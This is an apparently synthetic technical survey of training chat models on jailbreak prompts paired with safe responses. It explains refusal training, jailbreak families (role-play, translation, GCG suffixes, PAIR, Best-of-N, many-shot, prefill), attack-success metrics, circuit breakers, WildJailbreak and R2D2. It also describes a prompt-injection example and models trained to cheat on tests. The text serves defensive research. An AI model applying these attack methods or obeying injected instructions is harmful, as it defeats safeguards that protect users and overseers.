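# Training language models on jailbreak contexts paired with safe responses

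## How chat models learn to refuse and how jailbreaks get round it

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained language model answer a request it would normally refuse. It may surround a plainly worded harmful request with a fictional frame, a string of odd characters or a long invented conversation. An *adversarial context* is any input designed to elicit unsafe behaviour in this way, and the *clean request* is the same harmful request without the attack. Jailbreaks spread on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Some developers respond by filtering the model's inputs and outputs. Others train the model on adversarial contexts paired with safe responses, using the same methods that teach a chat model to refuse.

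### From predicting text to refusing

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given all the tokens before it. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, a stage known as pretraining, by minimising

loss = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The pretraining loss falls as the model gives more probability to the token that actually came next, regardless of whether the text is helpful or harmful. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model that has only been pretrained, which is asked about the capital of France and continues with more questions about capitals.

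Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns this text predictor into something that answers. Developers collect prompts x with good responses y, and train the model, now written π, to reproduce each response token by token:

loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, but counts only the response tokens. If the dataset pairs harmful requests with refusals, the model learns to refuse. During training, the model predicts each token from the request and the correct earlier tokens of the response, so if every refusal in the dataset begins at the first word, the model is never trained to refuse partway through a harmful answer.

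Good demonstrations are expensive to write, and people often find it easier to say which of two responses is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) exploits this. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, had contractors rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. The researchers then fitted a reward model r, a network that gives each response a single score. With y⁺ for the preferred response in a pair and y⁻ for the other, its loss is

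loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability that raters prefer y⁺. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The reward model is only an estimate fitted to the raters' judgements, and the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

In the last stage the language model writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning pushes the expected score up:

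maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model after SFT, and β sets how strongly training holds π to it. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), summed over all responses y

The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows quickly when the trained model gives high probability to text the reference model considered unlikely. Suppose we record only whether each reply is a refusal. If the reference model refuses half the time and the trained model 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37; with the two models swapped it is 0.51, so the order matters. Without the penalty, the trained model can drift towards strange text that the reward model no longer scores reliably, or produce only a few high-scoring answers.

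This kind of reinforcement learning is *on-policy*, meaning that the model learns from responses sampled from its current version, whereas SFT usually uses text written earlier or by someone else. Lambert shows that SFT and RLHF minimise the divergence in opposite directions, with SFT averaging over the dataset and RLHF over the model's own samples. In experiments Lambert reviews, models trained on-policy also forgot less of what they could already do.

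Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution, in which the probability of a response is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). One can turn this around and write the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Because the preference formula uses only the difference between two rewards, that term cancels, leaving a loss that needs nothing but pairs of responses:

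loss = −log σ(β · log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β · log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)))

The DPO loss falls when training raises the probability of the preferred response, relative to the reference model, more than that of the rejected one. The loss depends only on the difference between these two changes, and Lambert points out that DPO can lower the probability of both responses as long as the rejected one drops further. If y⁺ is a refusal and y⁻ is a harmful answer, a large difference doesn't guarantee that the refusal has become more likely.

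None of these methods produces refusals by itself. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first during training when a user asked for something potentially harmful, and asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Refusals appear when developers add harmful requests to the data, write refusals as the SFT responses, and prefer refusal to compliance in the comparisons.

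More recently, developers have trained models to do more than refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a method used for OpenAI's GPT-5. The model first learns through SFT to reason over a written safety policy. It is then trained with a reward that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and otherwise favours helpfulness, so it can give a safe partial answer to a question with both innocent and harmful uses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes this as part of a wider move towards using both SFT and RLHF to teach models to offer explanations and safer alternatives.

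The exact solution behind DPO also shows how such training can leave a model open to jailbreaks. It reweights the reference model's responses without removing any. If a harmful answer scores five points below a refusal and β is 1, the odds of the harmful answer relative to the refusal fall by a factor of about 150. A context that makes the harmful answer several hundred times more likely under the reference model can more than cancel this reduction, unless the reward model also penalises the answer more heavily in that context.

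### The main kinds of jailbreak

*Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides attacks by the attacker's access to the model. A white-box attacker can inspect the model's internals, such as its gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send text and read replies.

The oldest attacks need little skill and no access to the model's internals. In role-play, the attacker asks the model to play a character without rules, or sets the request inside a story. The attacker can also reword the request, presenting it as research or teaching or replacing revealing words with milder ones. *Breaking Down the Defenses* (Chowdhury, Islam and colleagues, 2024) describes work that got past GPT-4's safeguards by translating unsafe English requests into languages with little training data. Even putting the request in the past tense can work, by asking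 how people used to do something instead of how to do it.

Optimised suffixes are found by automated search rather than written by hand. The best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appends a string of tokens to the harmful request and improves it over many steps. At each step, it uses gradients to shortlist promising replacements for every token in the string, tries a random selection of them, and keeps the one that most raises the probability that the model begins its reply by complying. The suffix usually looks like gibberish, which makes it easy to filter, but it often works on models it wasn't optimised against.

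Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) uses another language model to write a jailbreak in ordinary, readable language and revise it based on the target's replies. It often succeeds in fewer than twenty queries, according to Chowdhury and colleagues. Best-of-N is a cruder method in which a program makes random changes to the request, such as scrambling letters or capitalizing them at random, and resubmits it until a version succeeds. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of a hundred tries would succeed 63% of the time. Real tries are not independent, but a success rate for this attack still means little without the number of attempts.

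Long fake dialogues exploit the model's ability to pick up patterns from examples in its input. The attacker writes dozens or hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then puts the real request at the end.

A prefill supplies the opening of the model's own reply, which the model must then continue. The attacker needs access to the model's weights or an interface that lets users write part of the reply. If the opening agrees to the request, the model is unlikely to refuse later, especially since ordinary safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply.

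### An early explanation

Later work most often starts from the account of why jailbreaks work in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes two causes. *Competing objectives* arise because a chat model is trained to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt on which these aims conflict. *Mismatched generalisation* arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a kind of input that never appeared in its safety data.

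They tested the first idea with an attack that asks the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic phrase. It worked on 22% of 32 harmful prompts against GPT-4, but on only 6% when the required opening was a greeting. Rules forbidding the usual language of refusal worked on 25%, and reversing those rules worked on none. These differences amount to only five and eight prompts, so their direction is more reliable than their size. They tested the second idea with Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-4 was more vulnerable to this attack than the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, largely because it was more capable. Encoded requests succeeded on 34% of the prompts against GPT-4 but only 3% against GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly because GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow the encoding at all.

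They found that the role-play template that succeeded on 75% of the 32 prompts against GPT-4 succeeded on none against Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. But Claude also refused a harmless control request that used the same template, and for each prompt, at least one other attack in the collection still worked against it.

The three authors concluded that larger models and more data alone would not solve the problem. They argued partly that the RLHF objective has a built-in trade-off, because its KL term keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour even during safety training. Their evidence was indirect, since they had no access to the training data of the models they tested, all of which have long since been superseded. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes their account as a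 prominent hypothesis and the specific reasons for failure as poorly understood. The account is probably most useful as a guide to where attacks will turn up.

### Measuring attacks and refusals

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. A person or program must judge which answers are harmful. Wei and colleagues read thousands of replies themselves and classed unclear outcomes separately. When they encoded requests in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 16%, refused 22% and gave unclear replies to the remaining 62%. Counting every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success would have given an ASR of 78%.

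Researchers now mostly use language models to judge replies. StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden questions released in 2024 with its own automated grader, addresses the ROT13 problem. The grader gives a refusal zero and scores any other reply on how specific and convincing it is, so a vague or garbled reply scores low. An average of these scores differs from the percentage of replies above a threshold, but papers may call either one an attack success rate (ASR).

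Defenders also need to know how often *any* attack works, since a real attacker can try several. Best-of-all ASR is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of a set of attacks succeeds. It can't be calculated from the separate ASRs alone, because it depends on whether the attacks succeed on the same requests. Suppose three attacks succeed on one, two and three of ten harmful requests, giving ASRs of 10%, 20% and 30%. If the first succeeds on request 1, the second on requests 1 and 2, and the third on requests 1, 2 and 3, the best-of-all ASR is 30%. If all six successes fall on different requests, it is 60%. If the attacks were statistically independent, it would be about 50% on a large set of requests. All three figures are higher than the average of the separate ASRs, which is 20%.

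Wei and colleagues provide a real case, with three attacks on 317 further prompts:

| Model | Separate ASRs | Best-of-all ASR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93%, 86%, 86% | 96% |
| Claude v1.3 | 87%, 89%, 0% | 99% |

All three attacks did well against GPT-4, but it looks slightly safer here than Claude because the attacks tended to fail on the same prompts. Neither number measures how well an adaptive attack, designed against the particular model or defence, would do.

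Many papers take their harmful requests from HarmBench, which has 510 harmful behaviours, or JailbreakBench, which has 100 harmful behaviours and 100 harmless requests on matching themes. With 100 requests and an attack success rate (ASR) near 20%, the standard error is about four percentage points, so small differences between two defences may be noise.

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so evaluations also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. Lambert recalls an early chat model that would not explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. XSTest has 250 safe prompts of this sort and 200 unsafe ones for contrast, and OR-Bench extends the idea to some 80,000 machine-written prompts. Both mostly test plain requests. WildJailbreak, a large synthetic dataset for training and evaluation,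 also contains harmless requests in jailbreak formats. A model that has learned to refuse the format itself, as Claude v1.3 seems to have done with role-play, could do well on XSTest and still refuse these harmless requests.

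## What it means to pair an attack with a safe response

A developer who wants a model to keep refusing a harmful request x, even after an attacker has wrapped it in a story or added a suffix, can train on the attacked version directly. Call that version x̃. The developer chooses an *aligned target* ȳ, the response the model should give to x̃, which is usually a refusal and sometimes a safe partial answer. Training then raises the probability of ȳ given x̃. The developer also keeps a *retain set* of ordinary harmless prompts, on which the model should behave as it did before. A simple version of the loss is

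loss = −log π(ȳ | x̃) + λ · KL(π₀ ‖ π)

The first term is the SFT loss with the attacked request in place of the plain one. The second term is computed on the retain set and weighted by λ. It keeps the model close to π₀, which here is the model before defence training.

Published methods vary this setup. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) also makes a known harmful answer y⁻ less likely, so its first term becomes log π(y⁻ | x̃) − log π(ȳ | x̃). Other methods use the model's own answer to the plain request as the target. If the attack includes a prefill, x̃ contains the opening words of the reply and ȳ starts after them. All these methods train the chat model itself on inputs that include adversarial contexts, with a safe response as the target in those contexts.

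### The worst-case objective

Raising the probability of one refusal is a stand-in for what the developer actually wants. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, write the underlying aim as

minimise over π: E_x [ max over x̃ in A(x) of E_y[h(x, y)] ], with y sampled from π(· | x̃)

Here A(x) is the set of attacked versions an attacker can build from x, and h(x, y) is 1 if the response y gives real help with the harmful request and 0 if it doesn't. For each request, the attacker picks the version with the highest average h over the model's possible responses, and training changes the model to keep that average low. The judge compares the response with the original request x, so a reply that goes along with a fictional scenario but contains nothing dangerous counts as safe.

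The search for the worst x̃ is called the *inner search*, and *adversarial training* alternates it with updates to the model. Collecting jailbreaks once and fine-tuning on them is a weaker version of adversarial training that replaces the search with a fixed list of attacks.

The idea comes from image recognition. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attacked image classifiers by shifting every pixel slightly in the direction that raised the classifier's loss. They then trained with a loss that gave equal weight to each original image and its attacked copy, and they recomputed the attacks as the network changed. On handwritten digits, the share of attacked images that the network misclassified fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left that share between 86% and 90%, so the improvement depended on training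 with perturbations chosen to raise the loss.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into the general form that later work uses:

minimise over θ: E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, label) ]

The parameters of the network are θ, and S is the set of allowed changes δ to the image, for example any change that moves no pixel by more than a fixed amount. The formula is useful because a small loss at the maximum means a small loss for every allowed change, including changes nobody has tried. Mądry and colleagues used Danskin's theorem to justify training only on the worst input found. Under the theorem, if the functions are smooth, a step that lowers the loss at the worst input also lowers the worst-case loss over all of S. Their networks were not smooth and their search was approximate, but the worst-case loss still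 fell steadily in their experiments.

The quality of the inner search mattered a great deal. Networks trained on a fast one-step attack with large perturbations learned to handle that attack but had no resistance to a multi-step one. There was some evidence that the multi-step search came close to the true maximum, since 100,000 restarts on each of several images ended at very similar losses. Networks trained with the multi-step search correctly classified 89% of attacked digits and 46% of attacked images in a harder set of photographs.

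### From a fixed label to a safe output

Goodfellow and colleagues trained image classifiers on slightly altered images using the labels of the originals, since a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. Hu and colleagues call the requirement that the label stay the same *label invariance*. They contrast it with *output safety*, which requires a language model to avoid harmful content whatever the prompt.

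The limit on δ makes copying the label legitimate. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that an attacker who replaces the cat with a dog has done nothing interesting, because the correct answer has changed too. Jailbreaks have no such limit. Instructions for making a weapon are harmful whether the prompt is one line or two hundred pages, so the attacked version need not resemble the original, and A(x) has no natural boundary. It is also unclear what should count as an attack. Rando and colleagues give the example of a user who pastes in harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, which produces a harmful output but reveals no meaningful weakness.

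The guarantee that made the image version attractive is weaker for text. Text is made of discrete tokens, and Rando and colleagues describe automated search over it as close to random search, with human experts often finding the strongest attacks. The inner search therefore returns an attack that works, but a developer has little reason to think it is the strongest one. If the model then resists that attack, the training loss is low, but the maximum loss over all attacks may still be high.

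The developer also has to choose which safe response to use as the target, a decision that a label does not require, and the choice affects how the model behaves after training. If someone hides a request for a poison recipe in a short story, the model could refuse, or it could write the story and leave out the chemistry. Both are safe, but the second is more helpful. For a request translated into Zulu, a stock refusal in English is safe but rather poor.

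A chat model can also reach zero expected harm, and zero ASR, by refusing everything. Only the retain set penalizes this degenerate solution. In digit classification, the ordinary training loss already penalizes the equivalent, because a classifier that always answers "seven" is wrong about 90% of the time. Mądry and colleagues saw very small networks collapse to a single answer under strong attacks, but their loss was high.

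Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for one round with and without a term that held it to its old behaviour on harmless prompts, then tested it on the safe questions in XSTest. The original model answered 80% of them, the model trained with the term answered 76%, and the model trained without it answered none. A variant that used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on refusals answered 40% with its own version of the term and 1% without it. One round of training on one small model is limited evidence about the size of the term's effect, but the fall to zero without it leaves little doubt that the effect exists.

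### A worked example

Suppose a model refuses a clean request with probability 0.99 and an attacked version of it with probability 0.10. For simplicity, treat refusing as a single event rather than a string of tokens. The two losses are

−log 0.99 ≈ 0.01 and −log 0.10 ≈ 2.30

The attacked pair contributes more than 99% of the total loss. Training follows the slope of the loss rather than its value, but the attacked pair dominates the slope too. If the model refuses with probability p = σ(s), where s is an internal score, the slope of the loss with respect to s is −(1 − p). Its magnitude is 0.01 for the clean request, which the model already refuses 99% of the time, and 0.90 for the attacked one, which is ninety times as large.

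Real models show a gap in the same direction. Akhondzadeh and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to 100 plain harmful requests and got a harmful answer to 29 of them. They got one to 91 with GCG suffixes and to 92 with PAIR.

The same arithmetic is also why developers keep searching for new attacks. Once training has raised the refusal probability on x̃ from 0.10 to 0.90, the loss has fallen to 0.11 and the slope to 0.10. Further training on that prompt achieves little, even if a reworded version of the attack would still succeed.

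The example leaves out that models refuse in many different words, which matters because the SFT loss rewards only the wording in the dataset. A model that refuses 99% of the time, spread evenly over a hundred phrasings, gives the dataset's phrasing a probability of about 0.01. Its loss is 4.6, twice that of the vulnerable model above, although it is almost perfectly safe. Training would mostly teach this model to use a particular sentence.

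### Training on the average attack or the worst one

A developer with several attacks can train on all of them or only on whichever currently works best. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, call these the "avg" and "max" strategies. The first minimises the average error across attack types, and the second minimises the error against an opponent who chooses the most effective attack for each input.

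Take a model that refuses under attacks A, B and C with probabilities 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10. Under the average strategy, C supplies 60% of the push, B 33% and A 7%. Under the worst-case strategy, C supplies all of it. The two strategies can also disagree about which of two trained models is better:

| | Refuses under A | Refuses under B | Refuses under C | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
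| Before training | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.03 | 2.30 |
| Model 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.20 |
| Model 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

Model 1 has the lower average attack success rate, but Model 2 has the lower worst-case rate. An attacker who knows which attack is best and has one try succeeds 70% of the time against Model 1 and 50% against Model 2, so the worst-case strategy looks like the right one for security.

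But the average is more defensible than this suggests. Adding the losses is equivalent to multiplying the refusal probabilities, and if the attacks' outcomes are independent, that product is the probability that all three fail. An attacker who tries each attack once gets at least one harmful answer 74% of the time from Model 1 and 76% of the time from Model 2. On this measure, which corresponds to best-of-all ASR, Model 1 is slightly safer.

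Results on image classifiers are similarly mixed. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) reports a slight advantage for the worst-case strategy, though not always, and especially not when one attack is much stronger than the other. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) identifies a likely reason. If one attack nearly always produces the highest loss, worst-case training becomes training on that attack alone. This seems a real danger for language models, because attacks on them range from gibberish suffixes to polite role-play.

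Akhondzadeh and colleagues take an intermediate approach. They run five kinds of attack against the current model and keep only the prompts that succeed, which removes attacks that have stopped working. They then cap the number of prompts for each request and attack, so that no single attack can completely dominate the average over those that remain.

### Changing the prompt, the response or both

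*Refusal training on clean requests* is the special case in which A(x) contains only x itself. It has a safe target and often a retain set, but it falls outside the family because its data contains no attack. The plain request can still be useful in a larger set. Akhondzadeh and colleagues included it when they trained Llama because repeated sampling sometimes produced a harmful answer without any attack.

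Training against *prompt injection* is more closely related. Here the user is innocent, and a third party has hidden an instruction in a document or web page that the model reads. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email, and the email contains a line telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The developer can pair this input with a safe response, as for a jailbreak, but the right response is the summary, and a refusal would be a failure. Forwarding the inbox would also be acceptable if the user had asked for it, so the safety of the output depends on who gave the instruction. Rando and colleagues treat prompt injection as a separate research problem. h(x, y) would need a different definition, and success on one problem is weak evidence of success on the other.

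In *recontextualization*, a developer generates a response under a prompt that encourages good behaviour, then trains the model to give the same response to a prompt that asks for bad behaviour. For example, the developer might generate answers under an instruction to be honest, then train the model to give those answers after an instruction to lie. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) credits the method to Azarbal and colleagues, who introduced it in October 2025.

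Recontextualization belongs to this family of methods when the second prompt is a jailbreak and the response is safe. Irpan and colleagues train a model to answer a jailbreak as it answered the plain request, and they class this method as a kind of recontextualization. Recontextualization can also target behaviors other than compliance with harmful requests, such as cheating on tests or flattery. A good first prompt doesn't ensure a good response. If the model lies despite being told to be honest, and nobody filters out the lie, the training data will pair a bad prompt with a bad response.

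*Inoculation prompting*, which two groups proposed at the same time, uses that last combination deliberately. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) start with training data that mix something useful with something unwanted, such as working Python code that cheats by hard-coding the answer to a test. They add an instruction asking for the cheating to each training prompt, and leave it out when they use the model. The model still learns to write code, but under ordinary prompts it cheats less than a model trained on the same data without the instruction.

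Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give a cleaner demonstration in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers in capital letters, with a system prompt stating that the assistant always speaks Spanish. When they removed that prompt after training, the model answered in English, often in capitals. They also trained it on insecure code, which can make a model hostile in unrelated conversations. Using a system prompt that described a malicious assistant during training greatly reduced the hostility.

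Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, and so reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. If the prompt already makes the response 90% likely, the reverse of the worked example, the loss is only about 0.11 and the model has little to learn from it. Wichers and colleagues support this explanation with their finding that prompts that drew out the behaviour more strongly before training usually suppressed it better afterwards. The correlations were between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. In the fifth, the model had never been taught to follow instructions, and none of the prompts drew out the behaviour.

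Inoculation prompting is not part of this family of methods, and for jailbreaks it works in the opposite direction. Pairing an attack with a safe response weakens the link between a bad prompt and bad behaviour, whereas inoculation keeps the behaviour tied to the prompt, which an attacker can supply. Wichers and colleagues tested six models. Inoculation made two of them more willing to misbehave on request, and one of those two also complied more often with the harmful requests in StrongREJECT.

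The trigger need not be the exact training prompt. Tan and colleagues brought back the broad hostility with a system prompt that only mentioned writing insecure code, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports misaligned answers from inoculated GPT-4.1 models even under some benign system prompts. Wichers and colleagues suggest adding examples in which the model refuses harmful instructions, which would restore the kind of training data that inoculation leaves out.

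### Circuit breakers and classifiers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) does without the target text. Its method works on the model's *representations*, the lists of numbers that its layers compute while it processes text. The method is meant to make these representations useless when the model begins to produce something harmful, so that it cannot continue.

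The training uses one set of harmful texts and one retain set. With r₀ for the original model's representation of a text and r for the current model's, the two losses are

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(r₀, r)), on the harmful texts

retain loss = ‖r₀ − r‖, on the retain set

The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so the first loss (rerouting) pushes the new representation away from the old one until the two are at right angles. The second loss keeps representations of ordinary text where they were. Training starts with all the weight on the first loss and gradually shifts weight to the second until the two are equal.

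Zou and colleagues build their training data without searching for attacks. For models that already refuse well, they even delete the harmful requests and keep only the harmful answers, so that the method takes effect after an attacker has got past the refusal. They argue that a defender then needs to cover the kinds of harmful output, which are easier to list than all the inputs that might produce them. Coverage is still partly a problem, because when they trained on one category of harm at a time, protection against the other categories depended on how similar those categories were to the training data.

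The average ASR on a Mistral model fell from 77% to 10% over plain requests and nine kinds of attack. Another Mistral model, adversarially trained against GCG, averaged 32%. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average fell from 38% to 4%, with almost no loss on general benchmarks. Akhondzadeh and colleagues later found the released Llama version much less robust. GCG never succeeded in their tests, but PAIR obtained harmful answers to 48 of 100 requests and Best-of-N to 59, and at least one attack succeeded on 98. Zou and colleagues had measured 7.5% for PAIR. Differences in the requests, the judge and the attacker's budget probably account for part of the gap.

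Circuit breakers share the goal of adversarial training and need a retain set for the same reason, but they fall outside the definition. The harmful texts need not contain an attack, and the loss specifies only what the representation should stop resembling, so the output after the interruption may be a refusal or nonsense. That hardly matters if the only aim is to block dangerous instructions, but it matters more if the model is supposed to explain itself or offer a safe alternative.

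*Input and output classifiers* are less closely related to this method because they leave the chat model unchanged. A separate program checks the prompt or the reply and blocks it if it looks harmful. A developer may well train that program on jailbreaks, which would be adversarial training in the older sense of Mądry and colleagues, where an attack should not change the label "harmful". But this doesn't teach the chat model how to respond.

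Zou and colleagues built a version that makes the contrast unusually direct. They used their circuit-breaker data to train small classifiers that read the chat model's representations as it writes, and they replaced the whole reply with a refusal if any token looked harmful. They set the threshold so that harmless requests were blocked about as often as with circuit breakers. Across plain requests and four kinds of attack, the results were close:

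| Defence | Average ASR, Mistral | Average ASR, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81% | 33% |
| Best classifier | 14% | 7% |
| Circuit breakers | 11% | 3% |

None of the attacks was optimised against the classifier, so its figures probably overstate its performance. Rando and colleagues warn that tests of output filters can also be biased when the filter resembles the model that judges the attacks. Such a filter can score almost perfectly by blocking what the judge would flag, while letting through harmful answers that both miss.

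## Where the attack prompts used in training come from

A developer who wants to train a chat model on adversarial contexts can pay people to write attacks or collect the ones that users of public chatbots write for free. The developer can also use a search algorithm to optimise attacks against the model, or have another language model generate them. These sources differ greatly in price, and each misses attacks that another would supply.

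### Paid attackers

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research hired contractors to try to get injuries past a small text filter. The team wanted a story generator that never introduced an injury. One model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, and a classifier with 304 million parameters blocked the new sentence if it seemed to describe someone being injured. The team trained only the classifier, not a chat model, but reported unusually detailed figures on human attackers.

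The team first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled story snippets. Contractors then wrote snippets that they thought contained an injury but that the classifier scored below 5%, which gave 1,492 training examples. GPT-3 paraphrased these, and the team kept the paraphrases that still got past the classifier. This added 12,514 examples cheaply, but human labellers found an injury in only 21% of them, compared with 46% of the originals. For the last 4,904 examples, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and ranked replacements by how much each would lower it.

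Before adversarial training, a contractor took an average of 20 minutes to find a failure by hand and 13 minutes with the tool. Afterwards, the average was 44 minutes by hand, with a wide margin of error (31 to 67), and 26 minutes with the tool. The miss rate on ordinary story text stayed about the same, with each version of the classifier missing two or three of the 2,447 injuries in a random sample of about 100,000 snippets.

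The team later wrote that it had fallen well short of its goal, and that its first announcement had been too positive. One member had used the tool for about 40 minutes to build a passage with an explicit violent death, and the final classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. The team partly blamed its own instructions, which asked contractors to push the score as low as possible. The contractors therefore wrote borderline cases with implied injuries, and many reused a few simple tricks. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting the last set of attacks. It suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier detecting features particular to the contractors' examples.

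Developers of chat models have hired attackers on a larger scale. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that Anthropic collected 42,000 attack prompts from over 100 crowdworkers for an early assistant, and that more than 350 people did equivalent work for Meta's Llama 2-Chat. Redwood estimated that its tool-assisted attacks cost about $8 each before the classifier became harder to fool.

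### Attacks that users have already written

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a way to reuse the attacks in public chatbot logs. The researchers took single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, ran the prompts on a lightly safety-trained model, and kept about 16,850 that drew a harmful answer. They read about 200 of these and listed 35 tactics. GPT-4 then separated the request from the tactics in every prompt in the set and described any tactic missing from the list. After merging near-duplicates, the researchers had 5,688 tactics, such as disguising the harm as humour or opening with a content warning. The prompts combined more than six tactics on average, compared with about two in samples from three public safety-training datasets.

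To make a new attack, a program picks several tactics at random and prompts a language model to rewrite a plain harmful request using them. Two filters remove rewrites that are off topic or no longer harmful. The researchers used this method to build WildJailbreak, which contains 50,050 plain harmful requests and 82,728 attack versions of them. At Redwood's price per attack, 82,728 attacks would cost about $660,000. For training, each attack is paired with the refusal that GPT-3.5 had already written for the plain request.

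The dataset also has 50,050 plain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and 78,706 harmless requests rewritten in the style of a jailbreak, all with helpful answers. To find out what each part contributes, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples, with refusals removed, plus different parts of WildJailbreak. In the table, DAN is a separate collection of hand-written role-play jailbreaks.

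| Safety data added | ASR, plain requests | ASR, WildJailbreak attacks | ASR, DAN attacks | Harmless attack-style prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 71% | 66% | 1% |
| Plain requests, harmful and harmless | 2% | 58% | 44% | 1% |
| Attack-style prompts, harmful only | 32% | 1% | 44% | 55% |
| Attack-style prompts, harmful and harmless | 21% | 3% | 16% | 3% |
| All four kinds | 3% | 2% | 14% | 2% |

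Training on attacks without harmless look-alikes made the model refuse more than half of the harmless prompts written like attacks. The same model refused only 7% of the safe questions in XSTest.

Training on the harmless look-alikes also cut the success rate of DAN attacks from 44% to 16%. This is harder to explain, because the look-alikes contain nothing harmful to refuse. A likely reason is that a model trained only on harmful attacks can learn to refuse anything that looks like a WildJailbreak rewrite, which doesn't help against DAN prompts because they look different. If half the prompts in that style are harmless, the model has to judge the request rather than its style.

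The 2% in the third column overstates the model's safety, because the researchers made those test attacks the same way as the training data. The 14% against DAN is a better guide to attacks from elsewhere. Mining logs supplies only tricks that people already use, and here only those that fit in a single message and that a moderation tool flagged. Adding 2,000 examples to a general dataset of 150,000 made a clear difference, but the model needed up to 60,000 to respond well more than 95% of the time.

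### A pool of optimised suffixes

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), a training method that updates the attack prompts as the model changes, which a fixed dataset cannot do. R2D2 finds these prompts with GCG, the gradient-guided search for suffixes. GCG's slowness was an obstacle, since it took about 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model with seven billion parameters.

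R2D2 avoids starting again each time by keeping a pool of 180 attacks throughout training. Each attack consists of a prompt x̃ and the opening t of a harmful reply that the prompt should draw out. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Pick eight attacks from the pool at random.
2. Improve each one with five steps of GCG against the current model, and put it back.
3. Compute the losses on the eight improved attacks and on some ordinary chat data.
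4. Update the model.

The total loss has three parts:

away loss = −log(1 − π(t | x̃))

toward loss = −log π(ȳ | x̃), where ȳ is a fixed refusal

chat loss = the usual SFT loss on ordinary conversations

The away loss makes the harmful opening less likely, but it flattens towards zero once that opening is improbable, so training soon stops reducing the opening's probability. The matching term in Hu and colleagues' loss, log π(y⁻ | x̃), has no lower bound, so it keeps falling as an already unlikely answer becomes less likely. The toward loss supplies the aligned target, and the chat loss plays the role of a retain set.

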